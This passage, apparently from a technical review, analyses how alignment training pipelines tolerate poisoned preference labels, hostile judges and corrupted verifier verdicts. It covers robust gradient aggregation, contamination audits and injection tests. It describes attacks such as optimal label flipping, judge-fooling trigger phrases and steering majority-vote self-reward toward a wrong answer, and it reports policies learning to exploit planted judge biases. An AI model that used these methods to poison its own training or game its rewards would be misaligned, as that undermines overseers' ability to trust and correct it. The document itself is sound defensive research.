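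A newer rule, which limits how far any single gradient can pull the result, comes closer. *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx, 2026) reports a κ of 2f/(n − 3f) for this rule. Combined with the condition κB² < 1, this gives a guarantee for hostile shares below 1/(3 + 2B²).

| B | Limit for any algorithm | Limit of the guarantee for Gaucher and colleagues' rule |
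|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 33% |
| 1 | 33% | 20% |
| 2 | 17% | 9% |
| 3 | 9% | 5% |

Allouah and colleagues tested four rules, each with nearest neighbour mixing, on MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits. Each worker held images of only one digit. All four rules failed once more than a quarter of the workers were hostile.

### What this means for raters who disagree

Suppose a pipeline computes gradients from 60 groups of raters. Ten groups rate medical answers and want more caution, 40 rate other subjects, and ten hostile groups push for less caution in medical answers. Only a sixth of the groups are hostile, but there are as many of them as there are honest groups rating medical answers. As with preference labels, only honest data about a topic protects that topic.

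The same ambiguity can cause honest minorities to lose their influence. Ten groups who speak a minority dialect and rate its use favourably may look exactly like ten coordinated attackers, so a rule that discards unusual gradients would discard theirs too.

Operators can reduce some of this disagreement by giving every group a random mix of prompts, so that each gradient covers the same subjects. They should keep each group's accounts together, because shuffling the accounts would spread the hostile ones over more groups. Random prompts can't remove sincere differences in taste, so G and B will not fall to zero.

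### What the 2026 results add

Gradients also vary by chance, because each worker uses only a small batch of data at each step, and a hostile gradient can hide in that variation. Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD*, separate this noise from real disagreement. If the noise has variance σ², ordinary robust training leaves an error of the order of

κ(σ² + G²)/(1 − κB²).

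If each worker instead sends a running average of its recent gradients (momentum), the σ² part of this error fades as training continues. For example, with κ = 0.125, B = 1, σ² = 4 and G² = 1, and ignoring constants, the remaining error drops from 0.71 to 0.14. Ruan and colleagues prove that the part due to disagreement is unavoidable with or without momentum. A pipeline using this method must keep a separate running average for each source, so it needs to know which source produced each gradient.

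*Byzantine-Robust Optimization under (L_0, L_1)-Smoothness* (Bolatov, Horváth and colleagues, 2026) combines momentum with updates of a fixed length, so hostile workers can change the direction of an update but not its size. This lets the proof cover losses whose curvature grows with the gradient, which is common in neural networks. However long training runs, an error remains that is proportional to the differences among honest workers' gradients. In tests on MNIST and a small GPT model that predicts text one character at a time, the method was more robust than momentum without fixed-length updates.

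Faster training can reduce the tolerance for hostile workers. Gaucher and colleagues treat the output of a robust rule as a slightly wrong gradient, so they can reuse existing theory about optimisation with errors. In the worst case, the tolerated share of hostile workers depends on the condition number, the ratio between the loss's steepest and shallowest curvature. When the condition number is 100, ordinary gradient descent tolerates a share of the order of 1%, and their accelerated method tolerates about 0.1%. Earlier accelerated methods tolerated 0.01% or less. These results assume a bowl-shaped loss, which language models do not have, so the percentages are only a guide to the trade-off.

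*On Johnson-Lindenstrauss Transforms for Byzantine-Robust Optimization* (2026) reports a method that reaches 86% accuracy when 60% of workers flip their labels, compared with 91% without an attack. With very uneven data, accuracy was 74% under attack and 84% without. A rule that treats all workers alike can't identify a hostile majority, so the method presumably has extra information. Ruan and colleagues note that methods which give each worker a trust score typically need clean data on the server. In an alignment pipeline, trusted labels could serve as that clean data.

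### When the plain mean does better

Most of this theory assumes that hostile workers can send anything. In label poisoning, a worker has false labels but computes its gradient correctly, which is closer to what a hostile judge or rater can do. *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves that the plain mean can beat robust rules in this setting if the honest workers' data differ enough.

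The five-worker example shows why. Suppose the hostile worker sends (0, 1), a gradient that false labels might plausibly produce. The plain mean is then (2.4, 2.6), which is 0.72 from the honest mean. The trimmed mean is 0.75 away, the coordinate-wise median 1.00, MultiKrum 1.46 and Krum 2.00. MultiKrum drops the honest gradient (5, 4) because it is the most unusual, and keeps the hostile one. When honest gradients vary as much as hostile ones, discarding outliers removes more honest information than false information.

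In Peng and colleagues' theory, false labels can move a worker's gradient at most a distance A from the honest mean. If a share δ of workers is poisoned, the plain mean's error is of the order of δ²A². The error of a robust rule depends instead on ξ, the largest distance between any honest gradient and the honest mean. For the trimmed mean it is of the order of

δ²ξ²/(1 − 2δ)².

When workers' data differ greatly from one another, A and ξ are of similar size, and the mean matches the best error any practical algorithm can guarantee, up to a constant factor. Ignoring constants, the mean's error is slightly lower than the trimmed mean's when 10% of workers are poisoned (0.010ξ² versus 0.016ξ²) and much lower at 30% (0.09ξ² versus 0.56ξ²).

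Peng and colleagues tested this on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, with nine honest workers and one poisoned one. When every worker had a random sample of the data, the robust rules generally matched or beat the mean. When each worker had only one class of image, the mean did best, although every rule was less accurate than it was without an attack. Here the poisoned worker held all the examples of its class, so the rules had no honest labels for that class.

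Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Topology-Independent Robustness of the Weighted Mean under Label Poisoning Attacks*, extend the result to networks without a central server, where each participant combines updates only with its neighbours. A weighted mean can win there for three reasons, provided the honest data differ enough:

- Poisoned participants make up a larger share of some neighbourhoods than of the whole network.
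- The honest participants are connected only through poisoned ones.
- The honest network is sparse, and some neighbourhoods have a high poisoned share.

In one test, one poisoned participant out of ten made up a third of some neighbourhoods. The robust rules had to tolerate 33% corruption there, while the weighted mean's error depended on the overall 10%. A pipeline that combines ratings within small regional groups and then across them could have a similar problem, since a few hostile accounts may dominate one group.

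### How much harm false labels can do

False labels can still do harm under the mean, despite its advantage under label poisoning. *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels* (El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi, 2025) studies an attacker with access to the model and its gradients at every step. The attacker calculates how far each possible flip would turn the combined gradient away from the honest direction, then makes the most damaging flips its budget allows. The paper proves that, for a simple classifier trained with the plain mean, no other choice of flips does more harm by this measure in a single step.

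On MNIST and CIFAR-10, flipping 5% of labels in this way could seriously reduce accuracy or make training unstable, and it generally did more harm than random flips. The attack also worked against the coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean, doing nearly as much harm there as a well-known attack that sends false gradients directly. With the same number of flips, an attacker who could choose among labels across much of the data often did more damage than one limited to a small part of it.

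The two lines of work are compatible. Peng and colleagues' bound on the harm from false labels can be large, and they used simpler attacks than El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi did, such as relabelling every 0 as a 9. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi gave every worker a random sample of the same data, so they did not test the case where the mean has its main advantage.

A pipeline's choice between a robust rule and the mean should depend on how similar honest gradients are. Judges that score the same answers should produce fairly similar gradients, so a robust rule will discard little of value. The mean may work better for groups of raters with different subjects or tastes. It is safe only if the pipeline computes every gradient itself and rejects scores outside the scale, because otherwise A has no limit. All this evidence comes from image classifiers, and a test on a language model trained from real ratings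 would be more convincing.

### Certifying the sign of an advantage

Some methods protect the reinforcement learning gradient without comparing sources. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) calculate how much the reward model would have to change to flip the sign of an answer's advantage and so reverse the direction of training.

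A reward model first turns an answer into a list of features, and its last layer adds them up using a set of weights. If only those weights can change, the smallest change that could flip the sign is

|advantage| / (distance between the answer's features and the group's average features).

SignCert-PO assumes that the weights could be wrong by some amount ε and multiplies each advantage by 1 − ε/radius, where the radius is the smallest change in the weights that flips the advantage's sign. Suppose two answers both have an advantage of +0.5, with feature distances of 1 and 5. Dividing advantage by distance gives radii of 0.5 and 0.1, so with ε at 0.2 the multipliers are 0.6 and −1. Training therefore reinforces the first answer at reduced strength and discourages the second. The method sets ε separately for each batch so that a chosen share of answers, such as 40%, gets a negative multiplier.

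Ono and colleagues trained small models to summarise text and follow instructions, and had a stronger reward model compare the results with human-written answers. On summaries, Pythia 1B won 60% of comparisons when trained with SignCert-PO and 21% when trained with a standard variant of GRPO. SignCert-PO had the highest win rate in five of six settings, but in the sixth it won 66% and the best competing method won 78%. The researchers tuned every method using the stronger reward model, which a real pipeline would not have. SignCert-PO still needed a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and its results collapsed when that penalty was very small.

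The experiments used reward models trained on too little data, not on poisoned data. The certificate would also cover poisoning if operators knew that the false labels had moved only the last layer's weights, and by less than the radius. But false labels can also change the features. An adversary who trains the reward model to reward a trigger phrase very highly may produce a large advantage with a large radius, and SignCert-PO would then treat that false reward as reliable.

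### A median baseline for small groups

In GRPO, the sign of an answer's advantage can also flip because one unusual reward can move the mean of a small group a long way. If five answers earn 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 1.9, the mean is 0.6, so training discourages the answer that earned 0.5, even though it is the second best.

*MC-GRPO* (Kim, 2026) uses the median as the baseline instead. Here the median is 0.3, so the answer with a reward of 0.5 has a positive advantage. The method samples one extra answer so that the group has a single middle answer, then leaves that answer out of the update because its advantage is zero. It also replaces the standard deviation with the median distance from the baseline.

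On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Qwen3-1.7B reached 78.9% accuracy with ordinary GRPO and two answers per problem. The median version reached 83.5%, close to the 84.5% that ordinary GRPO reached with eight answers. With eight answers, the median version did almost no better than ordinary GRPO, as expected if its benefit comes from correcting a noisy baseline.

The method isn't designed to resist an adversary and could help one. In the example, if the 1.9 is a false score, ordinary GRPO gives that answer an advantage of about +2. The median distance from the baseline is only 0.2, so the median version gives it +8. The other answers' advantages have more accurate signs, but the false score has four times as much weight. With pass/fail verdicts, the median distance is zero whenever most of the group gets the same verdict. The formula then divides by only a tiny constant, so it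 needs a safeguard.

### One judge behind every gradient

Robust gradient rules help only if the corruption is confined to some of the gradients. Suppose a pipeline divides its prompts among 100 machines but uses the same judge on all of them. If that judge favours long answers, every gradient contains the same push towards length, and none looks unusual. If the bias adds (0, 2) to every gradient in the two-parameter example, the mean, the median, the trimmed mean and Krum all shift by (0, 2). If the judge has a negative Youden's J, all 100 gradients can point the wrong way on average.

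The pipeline therefore has to compute a separate gradient for each judge, or for each base model if several judges share one, which leaves far fewer workers than machines. If one of three independent judges is hostile, Allouah and colleagues' limit allows a guarantee only if B is below 1. With one hostile judge in five, B has to be below about 1.7, and adding machines changes neither bound.

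## Putting a tolerance figure on a whole pipeline

Each stage of a pipeline has its own flip threshold, and these thresholds measure different things. A tolerance figure for the whole pipeline is therefore a list of conditions, one per stage, that must all hold. An operator can check these conditions by using trusted labels and by deliberately corrupting scores.

### One fault followed through four stages

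Suppose the policy writes 16 answers to each of 10,000 prompts. Five judges, each built on a different base model, score every answer, and the answer with the highest median score for each prompt wins. The pipeline pairs each winner with a losing answer and trains the policy on the 10,000 pairs. It then runs reinforcement learning, with the same judges returning a pass or fail.

The operator assumes that at most one judge is hostile and that 0.1% of answers contain a phrase that earns full marks from every judge.

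| Stage | Unit | Adversary | Assumed rate | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median of five judges | Judges | Controls whole judges | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Best-of-16 selection | Candidate answers | Plants a phrase that fools every judge | 0.1% | 0.32%, for a 5% risk per prompt |
| Preference training | Labels on one topic | Chooses which labels to flip | 1.6% | 20% |
| Reinforcement learning | Verdicts | Chooses which verdicts to replace | 0.1% at the start | 20%, but no safe rate for a phrase the policy can learn |

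The panel's threshold applies to the running example, where A is one point better than B, if honest scores have a standard deviation of 1. With one hostile judge, A's median is still about 0.4 points higher on average. But because the panel is so small, chance matters a great deal, and B wins about a third of the comparisons, compared with 9% when all five judges are honest. If the standard deviation were 2, one hostile judge would put B ahead on average.

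The preference threshold assumes that honest labels favour the better answer 70% of the time. The verdict threshold assumes a Youden's J of 0.8 and a policy that solves a quarter of its problems.

The phrase appears in about 160 of the 160,000 answers, and nearly all of them win, so it appears in 1.6% of the preference pairs. That is far below the 20% threshold, but the threshold assumes that honest labels counteract the corrupted ones, and no pair teaches the policy to avoid the phrase. If preference training raises the phrase's share of answers from 0.1% to 1%, and each step of reinforcement learning then raises its odds by 10%, it reaches half of all answers after 49 steps, compared with 73 if it had started at 0.1%.

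Reinforcement learning is therefore the stage most vulnerable to this fault, although its threshold for replaced verdicts looks high. Best-of-16 selection is the next most vulnerable, since it fails if the phrase becomes about three times as common. The stage with the smallest percentage is not always the weakest, because planting a phrase in a few hundred answers may be much easier than subverting two base models.

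### Why the percentages do not combine

The median of five judges' scores can usually tolerate one hostile judge, or 20% of the panel. But if 20% of candidate answers had false top scores, best-of-16 would return one of them 97% of the time, so an average of the two rates would describe neither case.

Multiplying the rates is wrong for a different reason. Multiplication gives the chance that several independent safeguards all fail, but here the same phrase passes through every stage and becomes more common. Calculating the rate after a stage requires a formula for what that stage does to the incoming rate p, such as 1 − (1 − p)^16 for selection.

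One fault can also weaken the safeguard against another. Suppose each honest judge independently gives false top marks to 10% of answers. A corrupt answer needs three false top marks to pass a panel of five, and best-of-16 picks a corrupt answer 13% of the time. If one hostile judge gives every answer full marks, two honest mistakes are enough, and the figure rises to 58%. The operator therefore has to recompute each threshold assuming the other faults are present.

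For this pipeline, the statement might read: "The results hold for margins of at least one point if at most one of the five base models is hostile, under 0.32% of answers on every topic contain judge-fooling text, under 20% of preference labels on every topic are false, and regular trusted checks during reinforcement learning find no spreading trigger."

### Estimating contamination with trusted labels

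If a share p of scores is corrupt, a random sample of n scores contains no corrupt ones with probability (1 − p)^n. This falls to 5% when n is about 3/p. So if an audit of n random scores finds no corruption, the corruption rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate of 1% takes about 300 clean scores, and ruling out 0.1% takes about 3,000. If the audit finds one corrupt score, the upper limit rises to about 4.7/n.

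If each of the four conditions rests on a separate audit at 95% confidence, the chance that at least one audit gives a wrong result could be as high as 20%. To keep that combined risk to 5%, each audit needs about 436 clean scores, instead of 300, before it can rule out a 1% corruption rate.

The calculation assumes that the auditor can recognise a corrupt score. That is realistic for a phrase that fools judges, but not for a hostile score that looks like an honest mistake. If honest judges are wrong on 20% of items, auditing 300 items estimates their error rate only to within about 4.5 percentage points, so 1% contamination could easily go unnoticed.

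The audited scores must also be independent. Gupta and Joshi cite a measurement in which verifier failures had a correlation of 0.53 within groups of eight answers to the same prompt, although shared difficulty may explain part of the correlation. By the formula for the effective number of judges, 300 verdicts from complete groups would carry as much information as about 64 independent ones. Auditing only one answer per prompt avoids this loss.

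A random audit can easily miss corruption concentrated on rare prompts. Suppose all 160 corrupt answers concern one topic with 100 prompts. They make up 10% of that topic's answers, but 81% of its winners after best-of-16 selection. A random audit of 300 answers from the whole pipeline would find no corrupt answers 74% of the time. Even a true corruption rate just under 1% across the pipeline could mean that nearly every answer on the topic is corrupt.

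A stratified audit samples each topic separately. Twenty-nine clean answers on a topic rule out a corruption rate of 10%, and 14 clean preference labels rule out the 20% rate that would reverse training. Auditing after selection also reduces the number of labels needed, because selection concentrates the corruption. Showing that fewer than 0.32% of candidates are corrupt takes about 935 clean labels, while showing directly that fewer than 5% of winners are corrupt takes 59.

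It can be useful to divide the sample by source model, attack and difficulty as well as topic. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that judge accuracy also varied with the model that wrote the output and the attack used on it. In a study that Gupta and Joshi describe, a verifier without reference answers rejected 49.0% of correct responses to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. Stratifying can't reveal a trigger that nobody thought to look for if the trigger appears only on prompts outside the audit.

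### How much a judge can save

Trusted labels are expensive, so an operator might collect only a few and use a judge to score many more answers. The usual method averages the judge's scores and uses the small trusted sample to correct their bias. Suppose a judge passes 80% of 10,000 answers. On 300 audited answers, it passes 81% and the trusted evaluator passes 75%, a difference of 6 percentage points. The corrected estimate is 80 − 6 = 74%.

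Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove a limit on such methods. With pass/fail scores and random sampling, no unbiased method can make the trusted labels worth more than

1 / (1 − ρ²)

times their number, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true ones. They also prove that ρ² is at most one half if the judge agrees with the truth no more often than the evaluated model succeeds. Such a judge can save at most half the trusted labels. An estimate that would take 600 trusted labels without a judge still takes at least 300 with one, however many verdicts the judge adds.

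High agreement doesn't remove the limit. If a model succeeds 95% of the time, a judge that passes everything agrees with the truth 95% of the time but provides no information. A judge weaker than the models it scores can even reverse their ranking. Dorner and colleagues show this for yes-or-no questions when every model correctly answers all the questions the judge does, plus others. The judge marks a model wrong each time the model correctly answers a question the judge gets wrong, so the best model gets the lowest score.

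In tests on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and MT-bench, pass/fail verdicts less than doubled the value of the trusted labels, except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. The proof does not depend on these models, which are now old. Larger savings are possible where checking an answer is much easier than producing it. If a judge makes half as many mistakes as the evaluated model, the limit on how much its verdicts can multiply the value of the trusted labels rises from two to four.

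*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the judge's true-positive and false-positive rates into the estimate, and can let them vary between kinds of output. Even rough limits on these rates are useful. If a judge passes 54% of answers and has a true-positive rate of 85–95% and a false-positive rate of 5–15%, the true pass rate is between 49% and 61%. The limits still have to come from trusted evaluations.

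### Injection tests

An operator can test a threshold by corrupting scores at increasing rates, such as 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 20%, on items where trusted labels show which decision is right. At each rate, the operator reruns the decision many times and counts how often it changes. The pattern of corruption matters as much as the rate, as the table shows for the mean scores in the running example, with a standard deviation of 1.

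| Injected scores | Rate at which B overtakes A on average |
|---|---|
| Random scores for both answers | Never |
| Zeros for both answers | Never |
| Zeros for A only | 14.3% of A's scores |
| Zeros for A and tens for B, from random judges | 9.1% of judges |
| Zeros for A and tens for B, replacing the most damaging scores | 6.7% of scores |

An operator who injected only random scores would conclude that nothing can reverse the comparison. The lowest corruption rate at which any tested pattern reverses it is only an upper limit on the true threshold, since a cleverer adversary might need less.

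The operator should inject corruption in the unit that each stage uses. For the panel, the operator replaces everything a judge reports. For best-of-16, the operator plants answers with false top scores and counts how many win. For preference training, the operator flips labels within one topic and retrains. The retraining will probably use a small model to save money, so the result may not carry over exactly to a larger one.

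Testing reinforcement learning requires a planted fault that the policy can discover and a run long enough for it to do so. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment with eight biases planted in judges. Policies learned to exploit six of them, after 68 to 478 steps, so a 60-step test would have shown no exploitation.

### What to report

Gupta and Joshi recommend a reporting protocol for studies of training on verdicts. These items bear most directly on a tolerance figure:

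- The verifier's version and settings, and how often it returns no valid verdict.
- Its false-positive and false-negative rates, or J with a margin of error, on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training.
- Whether its errors are random or depend on some feature of the answer.
- The results of deliberate attempts to fool any judge model.
- A trusted reward alongside the training reward, for both the best and the final version of the policy.
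- Results for several training runs, more than one model family, and each category of problem.

A tolerance figure should state the settings used, because they can change the error rate substantially. In one audit that Gupta and Joshi cite, four configurations of common mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same set of correct answers, which were written in different ways. The figure should also state the model family, because 44 of the 46 training studies in their survey used a Qwen model. It also needs the unit, the adversary and the aggregation rule for each stage.

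### When the model supplies its own verdicts

Some pipelines use the policy's own outputs as the evaluation signal. Usually, the policy answers a problem several times and the pipeline rewards every answer that matches the most frequent one. This needs no answer key, but when the most frequent answer is wrong, there is no uncorrupted signal from outside the policy to correct it.

Suppose the policy writes eight wrong answers to a problem, three of them identical. The vote wrongly rewards those three and correctly rejects the other five, so five of the eight rewards are accurate. Training then makes the common answer more likely. Once all eight answers match, the vote wrongly rewards every one, so measured reward has risen from 3/8 to 1 while its accuracy has fallen from 5/8 to 0.

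This also explains why the signal can look good at first. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, 92% of the rewards were correct at the start of training, even though only 37% of the majority answers were. Gupta and Joshi therefore recommend reporting reward accuracy. A pipeline should track both figures, because the accuracy of the majority answers shows how far reward accuracy could fall as the policy's answers converge.

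In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B this way on about 17,000 mathematics problems. Its accuracy on other problems at first matched that of training with true answers, then fell. Gupta and Joshi report that reward accuracy in one majority-vote run dropped from about 0.80 to 0.48 within about 260 steps while the measured reward kept rising. Tuning only delayed the decline, and even the most stable settings collapsed by about 1,000 steps.

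He et al. prove that if the most common answer to a problem never changes and each update increases its share, the policy converges on that answer, right or wrong. An adversary would therefore only need to make a wrong answer the most common one at the start. If 45% of answers are correct and 40% share one mistake, moving three percentage points from the first group to the second is enough.

Dataset size also matters. In tests by He and colleagues, runs with 32 or 128 problems stayed stable for 600 steps, while those with 512 or more collapsed. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) attributes collapse to problems sharing one model's parameters, so that reinforcing an answer to one problem affects the others. In extreme cases, the model gives the same answer to every problem.

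### Adding a little outside verification

A modest number of trusted labels can prevent most of this damage, depending on how the pipeline uses them. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of choosing which 20% of the problems get correct answers. The scores are averages over six mathematics tests for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model.

| Training signal | Average score |
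|---|---|
| Majority vote only | 36.5 |
| Correct answers for a random 20%, majority vote for the rest | 35.5 |
| Correct answers where the vote misleads training most, majority vote for the rest | 39.5 |
| Wang and colleagues' method | 43.6 |
| Correct answers for every problem | 44.6 |

The third row is a benchmark that no real pipeline could use, because finding the most misleading votes requires knowing all the correct answers. The practical method uses small classifiers to predict which votes are wrong and which corrections would change training most. It obtains correct answers for those problems, keeps the votes that look reliable and discards the remaining problems.

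Discarding probably accounts for much of its advantage, since it beat even the benchmark that always chose the right votes to correct. The other selection methods also did better when Wang and colleagues trained them only on problems with correct answers. A pipeline with few trusted labels may therefore gain more by dropping doubtful verdicts than by adding those labels at random.

Formal proof can provide the outside check in mathematics. *JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) takes the majority answer and tries to prove it correct in Lean, a program that checks proofs. If the proof succeeds, the method rewards the answers that match. If it fails, the method slightly penalises the majority answer and favours the more common of the remaining ones. With a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the method averaged 35.4 over nine tests, compared with 35.6 for training on true answers and 32.6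 for majority voting.

The proof check can be wrong because the software that first translates each problem into Lean can get the meaning wrong. Of the answers the check approved, only 84.5% were correct, compared with 75.9% for a language-model judge.

One of Chen and colleagues' comparisons also casts doubt on the precision of these scores. A variant that rewards the majority answer even when the proof fails averaged 28.3, while plain majority voting scored 32.6, although by their formula the two give exactly the same rewards. With a larger model, the gap was 7 points. Chance differences between runs or an undescribed difference in the set-up could explain these gaps, so the near-tie with true answers deserves caution.

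An outside check can help even when it is often wrong. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which only 25–39% of a tool-based verifier's approvals were correct. Training on a majority vote that gave approved answers extra weight still beat training on an ordinary majority vote in all 15 combinations of model and test. But discarding the answers the verifier rejected made results worse.
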